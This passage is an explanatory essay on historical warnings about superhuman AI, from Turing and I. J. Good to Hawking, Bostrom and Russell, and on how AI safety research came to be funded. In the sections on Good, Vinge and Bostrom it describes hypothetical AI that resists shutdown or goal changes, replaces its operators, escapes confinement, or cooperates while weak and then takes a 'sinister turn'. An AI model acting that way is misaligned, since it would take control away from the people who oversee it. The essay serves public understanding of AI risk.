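# Famous Warnings and Hopes About Superhuman AI, and the Funding of AI Safety Research

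## What is superhuman AI, and who warned about it before 2014?

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists yet. Scientists and writers have discussed the possibility since the early days of computing, some hoping for a world without drudgery and others fearing human extinction. Since 2014, famous people including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk have brought the subject to a mass audience. Over roughly the same period, annual funding for research on making such AI safe grew from under $2 million to hundreds of millions of dollars. It is hard to establish how much of this growth the publicity caused, partly because similar warnings had already been in print for more than sixty years.

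### The main terms

A superhuman AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks, not just one. Chess programs have beaten human world champions since 1997, as the ecologist Salvador Pueyo notes in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), but they can only play chess. A superhuman AI would also write better software than the best programmer and plan a better election campaign than the best strategist.

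Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, which is a lower bar than superhuman AI. A single system that could do a firm's bookkeeping, translation and most other office jobs would qualify. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but much of the argument about danger concerns how quickly AGI would become superhuman.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In the standard example of a failure, a factory gives an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and the AI converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the example in a 2003 paper and used it again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) retold it in 2015 in *Potential Risks from Advanced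 Artificial Intelligence*. In a companion example, an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In both cases, the AI pursues exactly the goal it has, but that goal poorly describes what people wanted.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would not count, because humanity would recover, but a large enough asteroid impact would. Some institutions use a narrower meaning. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* uses the term for risks that threaten the existence of the species. A future in which machines kept people alive but permanently powerless would be an existential catastrophe only in the wider sense.

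AI safety research is meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's list of examples includes work on calibration, which means getting a system to distinguish predictions that are probably right from those based on confusing data. Ordinary software companies also want this, so some funding estimates would include such work and others would leave it out. A total therefore means little unless the reader knows which research it covers.

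As of December 2026, AI exceeds human ability in some fields but not others. The strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code. The same models still get wrong some questions that people find easy, and they do worse at open-ended research than at tasks with checkable answers. They are not superhuman AI, but they are close enough to make superhuman AI a practical question.

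### Turing, Good and the feedback loop

The fear that machines will take over is older than the electronic computer. The timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 predicted that machines would come to rule over people and called for every machine to be destroyed. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, described how machines might learn and improve. He thought that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

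The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he already foresaw an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in extermination, and he thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The most quoted version comes from his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge reproduced that passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

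Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human engineer could, including a better version of itself. That version would be a better designer too, and its successor would improve on it in turn. Human engineers, whose own abilities would not have changed, would have nothing to contribute after the first round. Good called this repeated improvement an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

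Good's argument gives a reason to expect each generation to improve on the one before, but no reason to expect the improvements to stay large. Suppose the first redesign adds an amount *g* to the machine's ability, and each later redesign adds *r* times as much as the one before it. The total gain is then *g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …). Good's premises don't determine whether *r* is below 1. If it is, the total levels off at *g*/(1 − *r*). For example, if *r* is one half, all the later redesigns together add only as much as the first one did. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no ceiling.

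Vinge argued that more intelligent designers would also finish each round of design sooner, which would speed up the whole process. He also described how it might stall. If nobody could automate hardware design as it grew more complex, computers would become very powerful and then stop improving. Open Philanthropy pointed to chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. That is limited evidence against a sudden leap, since human programmers made the improvements and the programs weren't improving themselves.

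Good's paper was also more hopeful than its reputation suggests. Its abstract opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The famous line about the last invention includes a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought the first such machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000, which did not happen, but his guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks prescient now.

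By 1970 Good was more worried. People had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good answered, in passages that Muehlhauser collected, that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that the machine's motivation was what mattered. Good (1970) therefore proposed an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980.

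*Will the computer outwit man* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune* magazine, discussed the public's three main fears about computers. The second was that computers would become so intelligent and creative that they would push most people into a humiliating, inferior role.

### Vinge and Joy

Vinge gave the 1993 paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still a few years away.

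The paper's main contribution was to argue that the obvious precautions would fail. To show why confinement wouldn't work, Vinge compared the machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the captors. Over several such years, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would also set him free. Vinge argued that building rules into the machine's mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favor the rivals. A legal ban, in his view, would only ensure that somebody else built the machine first.

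Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, disagreed about bans. A 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to people merging with machines, had badly unsettled him. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) argued that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology pose a danger that bombs do not, because they can copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the treaties that followed. He admitted that robotics would be harder to police, because companies rather than armies were developing it and inspectors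 would have to look inside them.

The essay got a great deal of attention. Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that summer that it was "getting a lot of buzz", and mentioned a CNN interview and several forums at the Aspen Institute. Joy was also an insider who had co-chaired the president's advisory committee on information technology. He complained that many people who knew of the dangers stayed silent or replied, correctly, that others had written about them before.

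Good wanted the machine built soon, and later wanted an association. Vinge thought the event was unavoidable if it was possible, said that AI research should not lose funding, and suggested projects in which people and computers would work as a team. Joy wanted scientists to stop. None of them proposed a program of research on keeping advanced AI safe that a foundation could have funded, which may be part of why no foundation funded one.

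### Three institutes on small budgets

In July 2000, thirty years after Good proposed an association, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It is the first organization of this kind listed in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. The institute first aimed to build a self-improving AI that would be friendly to people, but later turned to reducing the risk of an unfriendly one. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Pueyo, the habit of treating superintelligence as either hostile or friendly, and so as either the worst or the best thing that could happen to humanity, comes from Yudkowsky's 2001 writing. The investor Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were key funders in these early years.

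Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford followed in 2005, at first for only three years, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Final Report*. Bostrom had heard that James Martin, a wealthy author on computing, planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and took the idea to the university's development office. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also includes a story, hazy after twenty years, that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small portion of it paid to start the institute.

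The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started much more publicly. Its founders were Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees's worries went back at least to his 2003 book *Our Final Hour*, the South China Morning Post reported. The founders announced the center in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding. Nine months later, its acting manager reported a seed donation from Tallinn, a host within the university and a pending application to the European Research Council in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*.

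Open Philanthropy's figures show how small this funding was. The Oxford institute had a budget of about £700,000 in 2013, which covered work on all kinds of existential risk. MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014. There was almost no public money for studying whether building something like a mind was safe, but Pueyo mentions that the European Commission had put €1 billion behind the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate a complete human brain.

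### How to tell whether a statement moved money

Joy's warning got attention from *Wired*, CNN and policymakers in Washington, but no visible stream of research grants followed. Bostrom's institute came out of a conversation. So a famous warning is not enough to produce funding, and it is not always needed. A warning might still have made the difference in a particular case, which one can judge from the funder's stated motive, the order of events, and what would have happened without the warning.

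A stated motive is the funder's own account of why it gave. Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives neglect as the reason, saying that the amount of work under way was "well short of what it productively could be", despite recent media attention. Such first-hand accounts are often the best evidence available, but funders write them for publication, and a funder that prides itself on careful analysis will more readily credit that analysis than a headline. It may also not know what first drew its attention to the subject.

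The order of events is easier to check, but also much easier to misread. It can rule out a cause, since a speech in December can't have prompted a grant made the previous June, but it can rarely establish one. Warnings appeared in 1951, 1959, 1965, 1970, 1993, 2000 and 2003, so any grant comes after some warning. Joy's essay looks like the cause of Yudkowsky's institute only because the institute opened three months later. The institute's purpose was to build an intelligent machine, which Joy wanted people to stop doing.

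Dates also mislead because the public learns of a decision only once it has been made. Open Philanthropy's published notes show that staff of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which it grew, spoke with the Singularity Institute and with Tallinn in 2011, three years before the best-known warnings. Sometimes the donation comes before the warning. Hawking had joined the advisory board of the Cambridge center by mid-2013, when Tallinn's donation was already paying for its launch, so donations may have helped bring about the famous statements as well as resulted from them. Alternatively, progress in AI may have alarmed the speaker and the donor independently.

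The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the statement, is what one most wants to know, but nobody can observe it. One can look for plans the donor wrote down beforehand, a second donor who was ready to pay, or a similar period that lacked either the warnings or the money. The decades before 2014 offer a rough comparison of this kind, because there were plenty of warnings and very little money. The comparison is rough because the machines were different. Joy wrote that, in all his years of designing software and microprocessors, he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and donors in 2015 had seen computers do things that donors in 2000 had not.

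Even a clear effect may be smaller than the size of the grant suggests. If a speech led a donor to give $10 million in 2015 that they would otherwise have given in 2018, the field received the money three years earlier but no more of it.

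## What did Stephen Hawking say about AI, and does his argument hold?

Stephen Hawking was a Cambridge physicist who worked on gravity and black holes and never did research on AI. He spoke often about superhuman AI between the spring of 2014 and his death in March 2018, and a posthumous book repeated much of what he had said. He nearly always argued that people should do far more research on keeping such AI beneficial. That argument holds up better than the phrase that made it famous, that AI will prove "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity".

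### The article of 2014

The first statement was a short article by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014). The Huffington Post, an American website, ran it before the British newspaper The Independent published it on May 1, 2014. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The other two authors, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, are physicists at MIT, and Wilczek has a Nobel Prize.

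Hawking and his three co-writers opened their article in The Independent with *Transcendence*, a film about AI then in cinemas. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They saw self-driving cars, Siri and a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as early results of a commercial race, and they thought AI might help to end war, disease and poverty. Creating it, they wrote, would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. They worried about weapons that pick their own targets, about jobs, and about machines that could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons people cannot understand. They argued that AI's effect depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all.

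Most of the article's wording seems to be Tegmark's. His earlier Edge essay, *Life As We Know It*, already has the machines that outsmart markets and out-invent researchers, the same passage on Good and Vinge, and the phrase "best or worst thing ever to happen to life as we know it". The Humanist's *COSMIC QUEST* credited Tegmark with having "rallied" Hawking and the others. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) described the article as the first project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that he and four others had started the year the article appeared. Hawking evidently liked the "best or worst thing" phrase, because he used it until he died.

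### From the BBC to the posthumous book

Hawking gave his darkest warning in December 2014, when the BBC asked him about a new Intel system that helped him speak. Its software learned how he thought and suggested his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes his reply that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He explained, as the May article had only hinted, that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He also said, though few people remember it, that the primitive AI of the day had been very useful.

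The BBC contrasted Hawking's view with that of Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter thought nobody could know whether a machine smarter than people would help them infinitely, ignore and sideline them, or conceivably destroy them, but he was betting on a good result.

Hawking made his most careful statements in answers to questions on Reddit. The moderators gathered the questions on July 27, 2015, and posted his answers in October, according to Hawking and r/Science AMAs (2023), in *Science AMA Series*. A teacher complained that students always wanted to talk about the Terminator. In a reply that Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented the issue and explained that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Someone who runs a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in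 the valley, the ants drown. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could treat people the same way. The Independent reported this under a headline saying that AI could wipe out humanity.

Hawking also wrote on Reddit that AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would come, so people shouldn't trust anyone who claimed to be sure that it would, or would not, happen in their lifetime. But working out how to make AI beneficial might take decades, so he wanted the research to start at once rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

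By then he had given a talk on AI at a Google conference outside London, which Tegmark (2015) called inspiring in *Hawking AI speech*. On October 19, 2016, Hawking spoke at the opening of the £10 million Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. *LCFI Launch* (Hawking, 2016), the transcript, has the fullest short version of his argument. He hoped AI might help undo some of the damage industrialization had done to nature, and feared it could develop "a will of its own". He also believed that the warning had worked. Recalling that he and others had called for more research in 2014, he added, "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!"

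He sounded more cheerful a year later, when he addressed the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, by video link on November 6, 2017. Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017) recounted the speech, and Ingham quoted it at length in *Stephen Hawking*. "I am an optimist," he said, and he believed AI could work in harmony with people if they prepared for the dangers well in advance. He discussed a draft report in which members of the European Parliament had called for rules on robots. He also said that people could not know whether AI would infinitely help them, ignore and sideline them, or conceivably destroy them, which repeats Carpenter's list from the BBC article almost word for word. Only a week earlier, though, he had told *Wired* that AI would eventually replace humans, according to Detrick's *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial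 Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill* (2017).

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death. His daughter explained in an afterword, quoted in Tatu's *Parting Shots*, that he had worked on the book to bring his recent writings together in one volume, so the chapter on AI repeats earlier material, including the comparison with ants and the phrase "best or worst". The chapter also estimates that computers will overtake people within the next hundred years. Near the end, in a passage highlighted by Business Insider India's *Stephen Hawking feared intelligent machines could destroy humans with weapons* (2018), Hawking notes that people had plenty of accidents with fire before they invented the extinguisher, but says they may get only one chance with strong AI.

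Reviewers disagreed about the book's mood. Michigan Public (2018) reported that Hawking believed, with some worry, that people would develop a good relationship with intelligent machines, while Notre Dame Magazine's *What I'm Reading* found a pessimistic view "on full display" in the AI chapter. Both readings are fair, because Hawking told readers not to fear change but admitted in the same chapter that, although he was known as an optimist about the human race, he was not so sure.

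Hawking's tone therefore varied with the occasion and did not steadily darken or brighten, but he hedged less over time. In 2014 he said AI was "potentially" the best or worst thing to happen to humanity. In 2015 he said it was "likely" to be one or the other, and in 2016 and 2017 he said it "will be". He never gave a reason for the added confidence, and since he reused so much of his material, he may simply have left out the qualifier as he repeated himself.

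### The message from the aliens

The 2014 article compares AI to the arrival of a superior alien civilization. If the aliens sent the message "We'll arrive in a few decades," the four wrote, people probably wouldn't just reply, "OK, call us when you get here," and promise to leave the lights on. Yet they thought humanity was responding to AI in more or less that way.

The story is aimed at people who think that a distant event needs no preparation. If aliens gave a few decades' notice of their landing, most people would want to use the time to prepare. The argument works even if the aliens aren't hostile, as long as they are much more capable than people and nobody knows what they want.

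The comparison with aliens overstates how urgent it is to prepare for AI and understates how much research could achieve. The aliens have announced that they are coming, whereas nobody in 2014 had any such assurance about AI. The aliens' intentions are also already formed, whatever people do before they arrive. But people build AI, so they can try to shape its goals, build it later, or not build it.

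Russell retold the alien story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where the aliens give 30 to 50 years' warning by email and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. Four years later, after more than 30,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, he told Henshall, in *Stuart Russell*, that "humanity returned to the office". He also thought it had become much more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

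### Four premises

Put together from these statements, Hawking's argument has four premises:

1. Brains and computers do not differ in principle in what they can achieve.
2. Computers can therefore match human intelligence and go on to surpass it.
3. The goals of a superhuman machine may conflict with human goals.
4. Little research addresses that conflict.

He concluded that people should do more of this research, and soon.

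Hawking's claim about brains and computers is a claim about physics. According to the 2014 article, no physical law prevents particles from forming something that computes better than the particles in a human head. One can reject this by holding that minds contain something nonphysical, but Tegmark noted that scientists' support for that view has gradually dwindled. Denying that a computer could ever be conscious doesn't refute Hawking's claim, because he was talking about what machines can achieve, and a machine that felt nothing could still plan better than a general.

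Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) responded to the book by asking whether doomsday headlines can stand in for deep knowledge of a subject. That is mostly a complaint about Hawking's expertise, which is a separate issue from whether his argument holds. A better objection is that nobody has a good theory of intelligence, so nobody can be sure that a computer could have all of it. I. J. Good might have replied that builders can manage without such a theory. Evolution produced human brains without one, and today's developers get most of an AI system's abilities by training it rather than by understanding intelligence first.

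Hawking's step from computers matching people to surpassing them is weaker than he made it sound. If brains and computers can achieve the same things, then computers can equal people, but it does not follow that they can do better. He needed some reason to think that intelligence can exceed that of the human brain. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, a report on the 2016 launch, gave one, which is that machines would be free of the brain's limited memory and slow biochemistry. When a Reddit user asked whether a creature could ever become more intelligent than its creator, Hawking replied that humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. But in neither case did the parents design their offspring, so a chess program that beats its own programmers would have been a better example.

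Not everything that is possible in principle will happen. No physical law forbids a city on Pluto, for example. In the book, Hawking tried to show that machines would probably overtake people within a century if computers kept doubling in speed and memory every eighteen months. That would mean about 67 doublings in a hundred years, which would multiply capacity by roughly 10²⁰. This is a huge assumption, and elsewhere in the same book he conceded that the doubling could not continue forever and had already begun to slow. Extra capacity is also not the same as intelligence. Still, AI has advanced so much since 2018 that his estimate of a hundred years now looks cautious.

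Hawking's argument in the BBC interview also assumed that biology would hold humans back, which he did not entirely believe. He expected people to use gene editing to improve their memory, resistance to disease and life expectancy. In extracts published in *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (de Haldevang, 2018), he wrote that there was "no time to wait for Darwinian evolution". But he estimated that genetic redesign would take about a thousand years and that computers would overtake humans in about a hundred, so gene editing would come too late to keep humans ahead.

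### Why the goals might conflict

Hawking explained the conflict of goals in two ways, and his ant analogy is much better than his phrase "a will of its own." An AI with a will of its own sounds like a machine that wakes up and rebels, which is the Terminator story he had complained about. In the analogy, the ants are harmed without any rebellion, because the engineer has an ordinary, even admirable goal, the anthill is in the way, and nobody has told the engineer to care about ants.

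A biologist on Reddit questioned this, arguing that living things compete for resources because billions of years of selection have made them good at reproducing. AI has no such history, so why would it want to take over anything? Hawking accepted the point about history and wrote that an AI designed by people can in principle have any goal. He then borrowed an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that, whatever an AI is trying to do, it is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist and has more resources. An extremely intelligent AI would therefore probably seek survival and resources as means to its goal, even though nobody gave it those aims, and people might lose resources they need.

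This answers the biologist, but it doesn't show that conflict is likely. The argument is strongest for goals that more resources always help achieve, such as making as many paperclips as possible. An AI whose goal is to water one garden would need few resources. The ant story also assumes complete indifference, but even engineers sometimes move a project to spare a rare species, and people can build, train and test an AI before it starts work, which the ants couldn't do with the engineer. Still, Hawking needed only the weaker claim that goals *may* conflict, which seems right. His remedy was research into making AI beneficial, which in effect means making it care about people.

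### How little research there was

In 2014 the four wrote that "little serious research" on these issues was going on outside a few small nonprofits, and they named the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, MIRI and the new Future of Life Institute. Three of them had an interest in groups they named. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge institute's advisory board, as University of Cambridge (2014) pointed out the month the article appeared, and Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The Independent's author notes left out both connections.

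The claim was nonetheless true, given how small the budgets were. But it was the only one of the four premises that money could make false, and funders have since spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety research. Anyone who uses Hawking's argument today has to show that current spending is still too little, which is harder than pointing to four small institutes.

### Best, worst or something in between

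An obvious objection to "best or worst" is that most technologies turn out to be neither. Hawking himself described several middling futures. In Lisbon he said AI might ignore and sideline people. On Reddit he considered a world where machines produce everything. Everyone could live in luxurious leisure if the machines' owners shared the wealth, or most people could end up "miserably poor" if the owners successfully lobbied against sharing it. The machines do what their owners want in both cases, so research on controlling them would not determine the outcome.

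At the Cambridge launch, the AI pioneer Maggie Boden gave a different reason to doubt the dichotomy. She thought AI's limitations were a grave danger if people used it uncritically. A hospital that relies on a system that is often wrong will harm patients, even if the system isn't superintelligent and the harm doesn't end the world.

"Best or worst" is too strong as a forecast, and the 2014 wording, which included "potentially", was better. The argument for research still holds, because it doesn't require that there be only two outcomes or that the bad one be likely.

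A small calculation shows why. The numbers are the author's own illustration, and Hawking never offered any. Let the best outcome be worth +1 and the worst −1, and let *p* be the probability of the best. If these are the only two outcomes, the expected value, meaning the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

*p* × (+1) + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

Now suppose that research raises *p* by one percentage point. For an optimist who starts at 90%, the expected value goes from 0.80 to 0.82. For a pessimist who starts at 20%, it goes from −0.60 to −0.58. Both gain 0.02, because the research moves one percentage point of probability from an outcome worth −1 to one worth +1. The optimist therefore has as much reason to fund the research as the pessimist, unless the optimist is already more than 99% sure that AI will go well.

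The gain from research is smaller, but still positive, when it involves a middling outcome. If a middling future is worth 0, moving one percentage point of probability from there to the best outcome gains 0.01, as does moving it from disaster to a middling future. Moving it from disaster to the best outcome gains 0.02.

Other assumptions matter more. Let *q* be the probability that superhuman AI ever arrives, and *d* the amount by which research raises the chance of the best outcome if it does. If there are only two possible outcomes, and the research makes no difference if superhuman AI never arrives, the gain is 2*qd*. If *q* is one in ten, the gain from the same one-point shift is only 0.002. If research cannot shift the odds, *d* is zero and so is the gain, even if the machines are certain to come and very likely to kill everyone. Someone who thinks the odds cannot be changed therefore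 has no more reason to fund safety research than someone who is sure that all will be well. Research could also lower the chance of the best outcome, making *d* negative. Tegmark recalls that Elon Musk worried at first that safety research might give reckless developers a false sense of security.

Hawking argued at length about whether superhuman AI is possible but hardly at all about whether research would help, and his conclusion depends on both. The same gap appears in Tegmark's earlier essay, which proposed that if there is even a 1% chance of a "singularity" within our lifetime, people should spend at least 1% of GDP studying the issue and deciding what to do. For the United States alone, that would have meant well over $100 billion a year. This rule is based on the chance of a singularity, not on what the money would achieve. The first few million dollars may well shift the odds in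 a field with almost no research, but it is much less clear that the hundredth billion would.

### One article in two publications

The 2014 article also provides a rough test of how much difference a famous name makes, because it was published twice. The Huffington Post version was out by April 22 and drew little attention. The blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quoted it, and the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the four institutes the article mentions, put a short notice on its website. Otherwise it mostly interested people who already followed the subject.

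The Independent ran almost the same text on May 1, with a headline that began with Hawking's name, his photograph below it, and his three co-authors identified only as "a group of leading scientists". This version spread much further. Electronic Design, an engineering publication, covered it in *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*. By the summer, Philosophy Now's *News* (2014) reported that Stephen Hawking had warned of the dangers of AI, and its headline didn't mention the co-authors.

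The two versions had the same argument and the same four authors, and they appeared only days apart, so their content can't explain the difference in attention. The prominence of Hawking's name is the natural explanation, but not the only one. A national newspaper has different readers from an American website, and journalists may pick up its articles more readily. The second version could also build on whatever interest the first had created. Hawking was an author of both versions, and the blog post that quoted the Huffington Post version listed him first, so the comparison can test only the effect of emphasizing a famous author more, not the effect of having one. Mentions elsewhere are also a poor substitute for readership figures.

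A cleaner test would have had the same newspaper run the same text under Tegmark's name. The closest case is an essay Tegmark wrote alone for Edge, a website where scientists write for a general audience. He had already made most of the argument there, partly in the same words, but the essay never became one of the famous warnings about AI.

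## Why do other prominent figures expect the worst?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Eliezer Yudkowsky both think that a very capable machine could end up with goals nobody intended, and that people might then be unable to stop it. Hawking only sketched this argument, but Nick Bostrom developed it at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that both Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended. Most of the best-known pessimists about superhuman AI do not think disaster is certain. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, though Yudkowsky thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

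### Bostrom: almost any goal will do

Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. He also argues that AI may go from human-level to superhuman so fast that people have no time to correct their mistakes.

The first step is the "orthogonality thesis", which Bostrom had already defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is whatever an agent pursues for its own sake. His thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, just as a road map is equally useful to an ambulance driver and a getaway driver. A superintelligent machine's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

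Many people object that a mind clever enough to run the world would see that its goal is pointless, or that killing people for it is wrong. Bostrom answers with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight pain on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, a machine could plan superbly and lack whatever it takes to be moved by moral facts, if there are any. Bostrom's Oxford colleague Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

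The bigger problem is that the thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely, and people don't pick an AI's goals at random. Bostrom tried to close this gap by claiming that a machine that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That claim looks much weaker now that developers start by training their models on vast amounts of human writing. The models can discuss fairness or grief fluently, but nobody has an easy way to give one the single goal of counting sand. Still, a model that understands human values may not act on them, and most of the later argument is about that possibility.

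### Bostrom: why a machine would resist

Bostrom's second step is the "instrumental convergence thesis". It rests on Omohundro's idea, which Hawking borrowed, that an AI would seek survival and resources as means to almost any goal. Bostrom also lists keeping one's current goals, becoming smarter and improving technology as such means.

A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would have reason to stop people from turning it off or giving it a more useful goal. Even without a fear of death, it would resist because either change would leave it calculating fewer digits. But turning software off and rewriting it are how people normally deal with software that misbehaves. People would also be in the machine's way, since they might interfere with it and they use resources that could go into computers.

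Even a modest goal, like watering one garden, may not avoid this. Bostrom considers a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. If each check halves the chance of an undetected mistake, that chance never reaches zero, so a machine that maximizes its probability of success always gains a little from another check.

But this works only if checking doesn't require the machine to give up anything it cares about, as Bostrom says himself. A designer could give the machine a small penalty for using resources, or tell it to stop once it is 99.9% sure. That looks like a good fix for a machine whose goals someone writes down, but it helps less with today's models, because developers shape their behavior through training and cannot simply write in a stopping rule for everything a model might pursue.

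Bostrom also concedes that expansion may not be worthwhile for a machine that lacks easy ways to gather resources or faces rivals of similar power. A weak machine might cooperate because that is its best available plan, then take what he calls a "sinister turn" once it has a better one. Testing a machine while it is weak may therefore fail to establish that it is safe. The risk also depends heavily on how quickly one machine could pull ahead of everyone else.

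### Bostrom: no time to fix mistakes

In the book, Bostrom calls a transition from human-level to superhuman AI fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a slow one unlikely. His reasoning starts from a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work, as in Good's feedback loop, the effort grows with the system's own intelligence, *I*. Suppose the effort is *cI* and recalcitrance is a constant *R*. Intelligence then grows exponentially, at the rate *cI*/*R*, doubling about every 0.69*R*/*c*. If improvement instead gets harder in proportion to intelligence, so that recalcitrance is *kI*, intelligence grows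 at a constant rate, *c*/*k*, and there is no explosion. By 2014 nobody had measured recalcitrance, so Bostrom could argue that a fast transition was plausible but not show that it would happen.

Critics have a good argument from the history of AI since then. Companies have released many generations of models, each somewhat better than the last, and have found and corrected faults along the way. Critics can argue that this will continue, partly because new chips and long experiments take time, however clever the researcher.

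Pessimists reply that a gradual transition can still be too quick. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was for years a leading advocate of the view that the transition would be more gradual than Bostrom feared. But in November 2026 he told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026). A year-long transition would be only moderately fast on Bostrom's scale. Developers could fix many faults in that time, but governments would struggle to negotiate a treaty.

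### Russell: getting exactly what you asked for

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Hawking's co-writers in 2014, warns that people may give an AI a goal that leaves out something they care about. His argument doesn't depend on strange goals or a sudden leap. Russell (2014) describes the problem mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine*. If a system optimizes many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. The result may be terrible if people care about one of those others. King Midas had this problem when everything he touched turned to gold.

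Russell's own example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is the software that chooses posts for social media users. Some illustrative numbers, which are not Russell's, show how it can go wrong. Let *x* be the share of posts that make a reader angry, from 0 to 1. Suppose the reader clicks 5 + *x* times per hundred posts, so anger raises clicks slightly, and suppose the anger also does harm worth 5*x*². The true value of the feed is then

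*V* = 5 + *x* − 5*x*².

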